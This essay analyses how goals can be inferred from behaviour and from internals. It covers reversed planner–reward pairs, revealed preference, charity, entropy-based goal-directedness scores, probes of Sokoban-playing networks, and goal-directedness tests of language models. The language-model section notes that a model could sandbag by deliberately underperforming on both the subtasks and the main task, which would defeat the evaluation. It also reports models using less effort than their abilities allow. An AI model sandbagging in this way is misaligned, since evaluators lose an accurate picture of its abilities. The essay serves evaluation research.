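An observer can't identify an objective from behaviour alone, because every reward function fits. We can pair any reward function R with a planner p that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour π. For a stone that lies still, R could be the number of paperclips and p could be "lie still, whatever the reward".

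Armstrong and Mindermann compare the complexity of planner-objective pairs by program length, as Kosoy does. They find that Occam's razor doesn't rule out a planner that ignores its objective, even though such a planner seems contrived.

For any planner p, they define a reversed planner, −p, which responds to each reward function as p would respond to its opposite. If p picks the action with the highest reward, −p picks the one with the lowest. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged:

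(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

In any reasonable programming language, the two minus signs take only a few bits to write. So if one pair describes a person correctly, another pair of about the same complexity gives her exactly the opposite aims.

The saboteur's policy in the running example is to take whichever available option leads to the worst outcome. The table gives five ways to split this policy, including three that Armstrong and Mindermann construct for any policy.

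| Reading | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Saboteur | Bad outcomes | Takes what she wants most |
| Perverse well-wisher | Good outcomes | Takes what she wants least |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows this policy regardless |
| Rule-follower | To do what this policy prescribes | Takes what she wants most |
| Failed rule-breaker | Not to do what this policy prescribes | Takes what she wants least |

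The perverse well-wisher knows exactly what each policy does, wants the best outcome, and always picks the policy that is worst by her own objective. She behaves just like the saboteur. Telling them the truth about the policies makes no difference, because both already know it. If we swap the results of the best and worst policies and tell them, both switch policies. If we block the worst policy, both take the second worst.

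The mistaken planner switched to the best policy once she knew the truth. Her choices fit a planner who wants good outcomes, but they also fit one who wants the worst outcome and always picks the option she expects to like least. Such a planner would also reach the worst outcome under the false belief and the best one after learning the truth. The experiment shows that the planner's choices depend on her beliefs. To conclude that she wants good outcomes, we also have to assume that she picks what she likes.

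The success requirement supplies that assumption, since under it we should prefer the reading on which the system does well. This gives the right answer for the saboteur and for the planner after someone corrects her, but the wrong answer for the planner before that.

Someone who only wants to predict the saboteur can use either reading, but anyone who wants to help her get what she wants has to choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that if a helper assumes nothing about how rational a person is, then whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

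They also argue, more tentatively, that the sensible reading of a human being is more complicated than the silly ones. It has to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is weaker, because the sensible reading may be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate such complicated behaviour. Similar reasoning would suggest that simplicity can't help us find the laws of physics, since "the universe began empty, and then everything happened as it did" is also a short recipe built from the events themselves. The reversed pair matters most here, and it doesn't depend on this argument.

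### What economists assume

Economists also try to infer what people want from what they choose. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a person's choices depend on her rewards, her beliefs about what her actions lead to, and how much she discounts the future. Without further assumptions, more than one combination of the three can explain the same choices.

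The usual first step is the equation

log(π(a) ÷ π(b)) = Q(a) − Q(b)

where π(a) is how often someone chooses a, and Q(a) is how much value she expects from it, including later consequences. If she has tea 80% of the time and coffee 20%, tea is worth log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 units, more to her. This allows for mistakes, but it assumes that people choose better options more often. An economist who assumed the reverse would conclude from the same data that coffee is worth 1.39 units more.

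Even with that assumption, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that some ambiguity remains. Suppose we gave a commuter ten points whenever she entered a station and took them back when she left. Ignoring discounting, the points wouldn't change her total for any journey, so she would make the same choices with or without them, and nobody could tell from those choices whether she cared about the points. This is a much smaller problem than the reversed pair, because the same journeys are best under both reward functions.

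We can also fix one of the unknowns and infer another. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that we sometimes know the reward, as when a player who is serving gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, which makes it easier to infer her beliefs. Similarly, if we assume that the mistaken planner wants the best outcome, we can infer from her choice that she has a false belief, whereas if we assume that her beliefs are true, we can infer that she wants the worst outcome.

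Economists have traditionally made the second assumption. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin describe the official method as observing what people choose and assuming they are completely rational. But in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), they point out that people often do things they would not do if they could fully assess the consequences. To address this, they propose looking at choices together with beliefs.

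Suppose a gambler has seen a fair coin land heads five times. She now accepts a bet that pays her £8 if the next toss is tails and costs her £10 if it is heads. On average, the bet loses her £1. If we assumed her beliefs were correct, we would have to conclude that she enjoys gambling or wants to be poorer. But if we find out that she thinks tails has a 70% chance, we can see that she expected to gain £2.60 and made a mistake about the coin.

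This method requires only that the gambler choose well by her own beliefs, not that she make money. It therefore also works for the mistaken planner, who will say that she expects her policy to lead to the best outcome. It can't distinguish the saboteur from the perverse well-wisher, because they have the same beliefs, all of them true.

Perhaps we could ask people whether they stand by their choices. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck gave people incentives to report which axioms of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The participants then chose between lotteries, and those who broke an axiom they had endorsed could reconsider. Many revised their choices to fit the axiom. If second thoughts are better than first ones, this is good evidence that the first choices were mistakes. But a perverse well-wisher whose second thoughts were also perverse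 would not revise her choices, so asking her to reconsider would not reveal a mistake.

People's statements are also behaviour and need interpreting like the rest. Armstrong (2020) notes in *Learning human preferences* that an observer could always treat them as moves in a game, as we might treat a dishonest politician's speech. The saboteur could endorse every axiom and claim to want the best for everyone.

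### Charity

Davidson thought that we can't interpret anyone without assuming that she is largely rational and that most of her beliefs are true. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. It excludes the perverse well-wisher, who would act against her own wishes in every choice, but allows for the mistaken planner, because she has only one false belief among thousands of true ones.

Charity therefore assumes a good deal of success, in that a person has to be right about most things in the world and mostly choose in line with what she thinks. Her plans can still fail, and one false belief can ruin many of them.

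*The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains that for Davidson this is more than a rule of thumb. He thinks beliefs are partly defined by their role in making choices reasonable, so nobody could have beliefs that didn't largely fit her actions. He also thinks that if several interpretations make someone equally rational and explain her behaviour equally well, there is no fact about which is correct. That would apply to some of the readings in the table, since the saboteur and the rule-follower always do what they most want and the indifferent person can't go wrong. If nothing else the person did or said favoured one of these readings, Davidson would have to call the matter indeterminate.

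McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objects to the principle of charity because it would guarantee that most of a person's beliefs are true. Philosophers have long worried that we might be completely wrong about the external world, and McGinn thinks it absurd that a theory of interpretation could stop this worry from arising. He would work out what a person has perceived before attributing beliefs to her.

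His method suits the navigation program with a map of the wrong city. The map is wrong about nearly everything around the car, so charity is little help in interpreting the program. But if we know which map someone loaded, we can tell what the program "believes" and then make sense of its directions.

Assumptions much weaker than full charity might be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about one another's aims and irrationality, so they must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. In his later article, Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which a machine needs only a few such assumptions, for example that people are at least weakly rational, plus some labelled examples of biases. It could then learn the rest from psychology papers and fiction. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are so tangled in the brain that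 a few examples aren't enough to separate them. He thinks being swayed by an irrelevant number, for instance, is formally very similar to having a taste for something.

None of this rules out saying that a stone wants to lie still. A stone with that aim would be perfectly rational and would always succeed, so the attribution satisfies the principle of charity. Charity helps to decide which aims something has, once we have a reason to think that it has any.

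### Whether supposing a mind is worth the cost

*Measuring Optimization Power* addresses that earlier question with Yudkowsky's condition that mentioning a target must shorten our description of what happens. If we don't know what a mind wants, we also have to use some of our evidence to work out its aims and its power. Our predictions of the remaining evidence must then improve by enough to more than make up for both the evidence we used and the description of the target, which Yudkowsky compares to making a profit.

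Suppose the saboteur repeatedly chooses among eight policies whose results we know. Recording each choice takes 3 bits if we have no idea what she will do, and none if we suppose that she always wants the worst outcome. If describing her and her aim takes 30 bits, the two methods use the same total number of bits after ten choices, and the second uses 30 fewer after twenty.

Saying that a stone wants paperclips but can't make any doesn't help us predict what it will do, because we already expected it to stay where it is. This gives us a reason to reject the description without requiring optimisers to succeed. A system can fail every time and still be worth treating as a mind, if its failures are easier to predict once we know what it wants and believes. For example, knowing that a doctor wants to cure his patients helps us predict whom he will bleed, even if bleeding never cures them.

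The test doesn't help with the reversed pair. The saboteur and perverse well-wisher hypotheses make the same predictions and are almost equally complex, so further evidence can't strengthen the case for one over the other.

Yudkowsky also accepts that the test depends on who is using it. A mind powerful enough to follow every part of a human brain might predict what people do without mentioning their goals. That wouldn't mean people had stopped trying to do things.

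### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues' measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, expresses prediction as a formula without assuming that the system does well.

We start with a utility function U and ask how something that cares about U would behave. To allow for every level of competence, the measure uses a family of models. For a single choice among n actions, each model gives an action a probability proportional to

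exp(β × expected utility of the action)

β measures how strongly utility affects the choice. If β is 0, every action is equally likely. As β rises, the better actions become more likely, and if β is infinite, the model always predicts the best one. The model is called "maximum entropy" because, for any given average utility, it is otherwise as random as possible.

The score is then

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [log(probability the model gave to the action taken) − log(1/n)]

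The second term is how well a random guess would do. For a series of choices, we add up the scores.

The mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time got its score of 0.19 in this way. With a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best model has β = log 2. Its average log probability is −0.50, which is 0.19 higher than the −0.69 for random guessing.

But β can also be negative, and the model then predicts that worse actions are more likely. So a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, and one that always runs away gets the maximum of 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this in a footnote, on the grounds that the measure is about how likely a performance is to have happened by accident. They add that one could instead give a negative score to anything that does worse than random.

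The next table applies both versions to the eight policies, with utilities from 1 to 8. In each row the system faces the same choice repeatedly and always gets the same outcome.

| Outcome always reached | Score | Score with a sign |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 2.08 | +2.08 |
| Second best | 0.70 | +0.70 |
| Third best | 0.22 | +0.22 |
| Fourth best (doing nothing) | 0.02 | +0.02 |
| Fifth best | 0.02 | −0.02 |
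| Sixth best | 0.22 | −0.22 |
| Seventh best | 0.70 | −0.70 |
| Worst | 2.08 | −2.08 |

A system that always does nothing is completely predictable but scores almost zero, because neither aiming for good outcomes nor aiming for bad ones would explain an outcome in between.

The mistaken planner, the saboteur and the jammed machine all belong in the bottom row. We can separate them by measuring the score in more situations. Suppose we swap the results of the best and worst policies half the time, and each of the three always has correct information about what the policies do. The jammed machine then gets the worst outcome half the time and the best the other half, so its score falls to 0. The planner always gets the best outcome and the saboteur always gets the worst, so their scores are still 2.08 per choice in size and differ only in sign.

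MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying U by any number except zero, including −1, leaves the unsigned score unchanged. So the score can show that the saboteur's behaviour is strongly related to how good the outcomes are, but not whether she is trying to produce good outcomes or prevent them. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair presents the same problem. Adding the sign settles the question by assuming that systems do better than chance at what they want, which is a mild form of the success requirement.

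The measure handles the stone. MacDermott and colleagues prove that nothing scores above zero for a utility function it can't affect, and a stone can't affect the number of paperclips. But for the same reason, the pilot who pulls on the stick after her cables have snapped scores zero for keeping the plane in the air. The measure therefore requires that a system be able to influence the outcome, even though it doesn't require success.

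It also requires a regular link between choices and actual results. The program with a map of the wrong city would score close to zero for the goal of reaching addresses quickly, because its directions have little to do with the real streets. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a low score shows only a lack of evidence for a goal and doesn't prove that the system has none.

In their experiments, the score fell as agents made more random moves. An agent in a small grid that moved at random 10% of the time scored 2.4 for the reward it was pursuing, and one that moved at random half the time scored 0.20. But success alone didn't produce a high score. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, a perfect player's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

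*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares an agent's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its capabilities. An agent scores 1 if it does as well as its capabilities allow, 0 if it does only as well as random, and less than 0 if it does worse. In one task, an agent has to build a tower of blocks. If it measures the blocks badly, it may not build the best tower, but it can still score 1 by making full use of the capabilities it has.

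This method allows for sincere attempts that fail. But somebody has to choose the task first, so the method doesn't identify what an agent wants. The mistaken planner scores far below zero if we count knowing what the policies do as one of her capabilities. Otherwise, she did as well as anyone with her beliefs could have done.

### Looking inside

The argument about the stone depends on behaviour being our only evidence. A completely paralysed man who longs for paperclips makes no more of them than the stone does. But a good enough account of what was happening in his brain might show that he was thinking about paperclips and how to get some, whereas nothing inside the stone would show this.

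Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of how internal evidence could help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only if he has both of the remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want to win the money and have judged the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will.

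Her decision fits both explanations, even though the two aims are exact opposites in this hand. But the explanations correspond to different algorithms. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, while the other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is *below* 50%. Someone who could read her algorithm would know which aim she had.

That works only if we understand what the parts of the algorithm stand for. A programmer can label a variable "chance of winning", but the label might be wrong, and brains have no labels. In a comment on Armstrong's 2020 article, Steven Byrnes asks whether even a perfect model of a brain would help without a method for reading beliefs, preferences and biases from it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* doubts that looking inside a system can settle the matter objectively, and proposes studying how goal-directed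 behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. MacDermott and colleagues are more hopeful. They think internal evidence might show which variables a system's goals concern, in a way that still holds when circumstances change, but in 2024 they considered the methods immature.

We may not always be able to tell from a program's internals whether it pursues a goal badly or pursues the opposite goal well, because sometimes there is no difference. Suppose a navigation program calculates how long each route takes and then chooses the longest. If it uses the times for nothing else, we could describe the same code as aiming for short routes and choosing badly, or as aiming for long routes and choosing well. In such cases, Hubinger's answer about the maze program, that its objective is whatever its search actually selects for, is a sensible convention.

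It would be different if the program also used the times to warn the driver about delays, look for a way round every traffic jam and recommend setting off early to avoid the rush, but still sent her by the longest route because of one misplaced minus sign. Most of the program would then treat short journeys as better, and the step that chooses the route would be the exception. A perverse well-wisher could be similar. She might study the policies carefully, warn her friends against the worst one and be miserable when it takes effect, yet still find herself choosing it every time. To call her choice the faulty part, we have to assume that the other parts are working properly, but not that she ever gets what she wants.

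## Whether optimisation can be found in trained networks when it fails

If optimising is a way of working, someone who looks inside a system should be able to find it even when the system fails. This is hard to test on people, but researchers can record and alter every number inside a neural network. Some of the most detailed work of this kind is on networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

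### Reading a plan from a network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned Sokoban by trial and error. Nobody had programmed it to plan or given it a model of the game. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of an 8 × 8 board.

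To find out whether these numbers contained a plan, the researchers used completed games to record whether the network later pushed a box off each square, and in which direction. They then trained a probe, a very simple statistical model, to predict this from the square's 32 numbers. Another probe predicted how the player would step onto each square. Both did much better than probes given only the board.

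If we draw the predictions as arrows, they usually join up into routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes a route ran through a corridor where the player couldn't get behind the box to push it, and the network then replaced that route with a longer one that worked.

A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so the researchers also altered the network's activations. They built 400 levels with a short and a long route, 200 for the player and 200 for a box. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the right direction to the first square of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, compared with when they added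 random patterns of similar size.

| Layer altered | Player's path | Player's path, random patterns | Box's route | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random patterns varied widely, but the overall difference is large. The arrows seem to show a plan that the network acts on.

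### Plans that fail

Bush and colleagues trained their probes to predict what the network went on to do, whether or not it solved the level, so the probes can also detect a plan that fails.

The levels designed to study failures have one box next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target looks like progress, but it blocks the corridor and makes the level impossible to solve.

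In several examples with long corridors, the arrows led the player straight into the first box, showing the mistake before the network made it. When the researchers held the player still for a few steps, the plan grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. Once it reached the entrance, the network changed its plan and pushed the first box out of the way. The network needed more time for longer corridors, solving at least half the levels immediately when the corridor's length was 2, but only after three extra steps when it was 14.

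Editing the plan could have the same effect as extra time. The researchers built a second set of 200 corridor levels, none of which the network solved without extra time. When they added the pattern for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box aside, the network solved levels it had otherwise failed. Some edits didn't help. In the second layer, for example, changing only the box's route worked no better than adding a random pattern.

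In these levels the network resembles the mistaken planner. It had a wrong plan and changed it after working out more of the consequences. If it had been trying to block corridors, extra time would have given it no reason to change its plan.

Bush and colleagues also removed the player from some levels, so the network could not move anything. It still formed routes from boxes to targets, though in some levels it later lost them, and nobody has explained why. Because the network can't affect where the boxes end up in these levels, MacDermott and colleagues' measure would give it a score of zero. Yet its internal process looks much like the one it uses to solve ordinary levels.

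The evidence on failure is limited because the researchers built the corridor levels by hand to produce one particular mistake, and the network may fail ordinary levels for other reasons. The network's plans are also easier to identify because it usually succeeds. We recognise the arrows as a plan for filling targets because most of them lead to targets. If every route ended at a wall, it would be much harder to tell a bad plan for filling targets from a good plan for something else.

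### Plans without a clear search

Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a search, but a system can have a plan without having compared it with others. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, looked for such a search in a network of the same design. They used difficult standard levels instead of handmade ones, and they too found a plan that affected the network's moves. But they concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't produce several plans, estimate how good each is and pick the best. They found nothing that represented the value of a plan, and the thinking time a level needed wasn't related to how many positions a standard search algorithm had to examine.

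They also explained why the player often walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box. This looks counterproductive because each step loses the player 0.1 points. When the researchers made the player wait six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared, so the network seems to have learned to walk in circles to gain time for planning. It also does this after it has made a level impossible, when circling only loses more points.

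Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out more of the mechanism. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square, and the researchers found that 59 store parts of its plans. Erasing what those channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%.

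Other parts of the network extend a route one square at a time. If a route hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase it. If there are two routes for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser and that a route's strength works rather like an estimate of its value.

This is less of a reversal than it seems, because the researchers found a comparison between pieces of routes, not complete plans. It's also debatable whether the network represents an objective. The training penalised every step, but a route's strength doesn't depend on its length. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because that one joins up first, and the researchers could use this to make it take the longer one. So the network's objective could include taking short routes, or its method could happen to favour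 them even though length isn't part of its objective.

The two studies also show how a network can have the right method and still fail. With a modified output stage, the network solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 × 15 but failed larger ones no matter how much computing time it had. In the later study, the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4. Longer routes then became stable, and the network solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had been trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

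### Ability and goal-directedness

Language models are much larger than these networks, and nobody understands their workings in such detail. Researchers often have to judge a model's goals from how well it performs, but a model may perform badly because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues use a score that is meant to separate these two causes, and they estimate a model's abilities from smaller tasks.

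In the tower task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement has a random error, so a careful builder measures every block several times. The researchers separately ask the model to estimate the height of a single block, and record its errors. They then simulate which blocks a builder with those errors would choose. The score is

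(height achieved − random height) ÷ (simulated height − random height)

On average, two blocks picked at random from five make a tower of 15 cm, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. The table shows two invented models.

| Model | Tower its measuring skill allows | Tower it builds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled but careless | 17.0 cm | 16.2 cm | 0.6 |
| Clumsy but diligent | 16.0 cm | 16.0 cm | 1.0 |

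The clumsy model builds the lower tower and gets the higher score.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025. All eight measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but the model still performed below its abilities. Those models are now out of date, but the method could be used on newer ones.

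The method infers ability from success at the smaller tasks, so a system can fail at the main task but not at everything. If a model did no better than chance at the smaller tasks too, the simulated height would equal the random height and the formula would divide by zero. The researchers must also assume that models use their abilities at least as well on the small tasks as on the large one. A model that deliberately measured badly in both would look like one that was trying its best but measured poorly. A low score may also only mean that the model was pursuing something else, such as finishing quickly.

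*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that consistent failure may reflect limited ability instead of a missing goal. In its tests, an agent coped well with changes to its task that left the difficulty the same, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour. The researchers also used probes to look for information about the goal inside the model before and after it reasoned.

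Probes might help find optimisation in a system that never succeeds, since the system could represent a goal without reaching it. But a system can also represent a goal without pursuing it, just as a chess commentator can keep both players' aims in mind without trying to win for either.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Another approach is to look for a pattern in the failures. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into two parts:

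error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose three people repeatedly guess the weight of a 10 kg parcel:

| Guesses | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 7 kg | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 7 kg and 13 kg equally often | 0 | 9 | 100% |
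| 7 kg and 10 kg equally often | 2.25 | 2.25 | 50% |

*The Hot Mess of AI* treats failures that come mainly from bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, and likens failures that come mainly from variance to industrial accidents. In an artificial test environment, variance became the main source of failure as models grew larger. This fits Sohl-Dickstein's earlier suggestion that more intelligent things tend to be less coherent and harder to describe by a single goal.

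The division doesn't require a system to succeed, though someone has to know the right answer. It treats consistency as a sign of a goal, which can be misleading. The person who always guesses 7 kg may have a faulty scale. If the mistaken planner, the saboteur and the jammed machine all follow the worst policy every time, their errors are entirely consistent, but only the saboteur has the wrong objective.

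Inconsistent errors can mislead too. An archer with shaky hands may aim at the same point with every shot and still scatter her arrows evenly around the bullseye, so that all of her error is variance.

### What training guarantees

Programmers know which objective they trained a network on, so they may assume that the network satisfies it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) calls this the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. In the paper's strict sense, a model satisfies its objective only if no possible model would score better across all the situations the model will actually face.

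They give three reasons why trained models fall short of this:

- The network may be unable to represent the best solution.
- The training data are only a sample of the situations it will face.
- Training usually stops before it finds the best settings even for that sample.

They argue that any one of these errors alone makes the assumption false. That is slightly too strong, because stopping early can improve a network's performance on new data and so offset some of the harm from a limited sample. But the assumption would hold only if the errors cancelled exactly, which is very unlikely.

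Practically no trained network achieves the best possible score, but many achieve an unusually high one, which is enough to meet the success requirement. The argument is a stronger objection to inferring a network's own objective from the one used in training. A limited sample is the biggest problem for that inference, because it changes what training rewards. For example, a network that learns to recognise insects from photographs taken among leaves may come to rely on the leaves, and then fail when an insect is somewhere else.

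Maier and colleagues then argue that such gaps could make a strongly optimised general-purpose system work against its developers' intentions, so there should be a limit on how far anyone optimises it. This step is more doubtful, because not every gap leads to disaster. In Neth's example, someone who starts with happiness and beauty both at 2 and maximises only happiness still ends up slightly better off. Maier and colleagues reply that nobody can tell in advance which gaps are harmless.

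### What a definition is for

How much a misclassification matters depends on why someone is classifying the system. Filan wants to recognise an optimiser from its code before anyone runs it. For this purpose, missing an optimiser is worse than a false alarm, because a programmer who wrongly suspects a harmless controller loses some time checking it, while one who overlooks an optimiser may put it to use. His test should therefore also detect optimisers that fail, since a controller that does badly in the laboratory may do better elsewhere. But it shouldn't raise too many false alarms. Chantiel points out that a test that also picked out toasters and leaves would be of little use here.

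The Sokoban studies don't yet provide such a test. Bush and colleagues had to run their network through thousands of games to train the probes. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues could read part of the mechanism from the weights, but only after identifying the channels by inspecting what those channels did during play. The network also stores its plans in a grid that matches the board, which makes them unusually easy to find.

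Chantiel doubts that it matters much whether something is an optimiser. People worry about optimisers because they can be powerful, so one could look for powerful systems directly. An advanced alien drone that took over worlds purely by reflex would not be an optimiser, but it would be just as dangerous as one. Someone looking for dangerous systems can tolerate a definition that leaves out the drone or includes a harmless planner, provided some other test finds whatever could do great damage.

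A test that looks for high scores may overlook an optimiser that fails. The officials who ordered the killing of sparrows scored very badly on their objective of producing more grain. They would have scored highly on causing famine, but only if someone had thought to test for that. They were dangerous because they were wrong about what their plan would achieve but could still mobilise a country to carry it out.

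A failure may also be temporary. The Sokoban network blocked corridors at first but solved the levels after a few more steps of computation. If the drone's reflexes stopped working in a new environment, the drone could not work out better ones, whereas an optimiser might find another plan.

Correcting a failing optimiser can make it more dangerous. Suppose a would-be poisoner mistakes sugar for arsenic and puts it in her neighbour's tea every day. The neighbour is unharmed, so anyone who checks only the results will find nothing wrong. Someone who knows what she intends will want to stop her before she notices her mistake.
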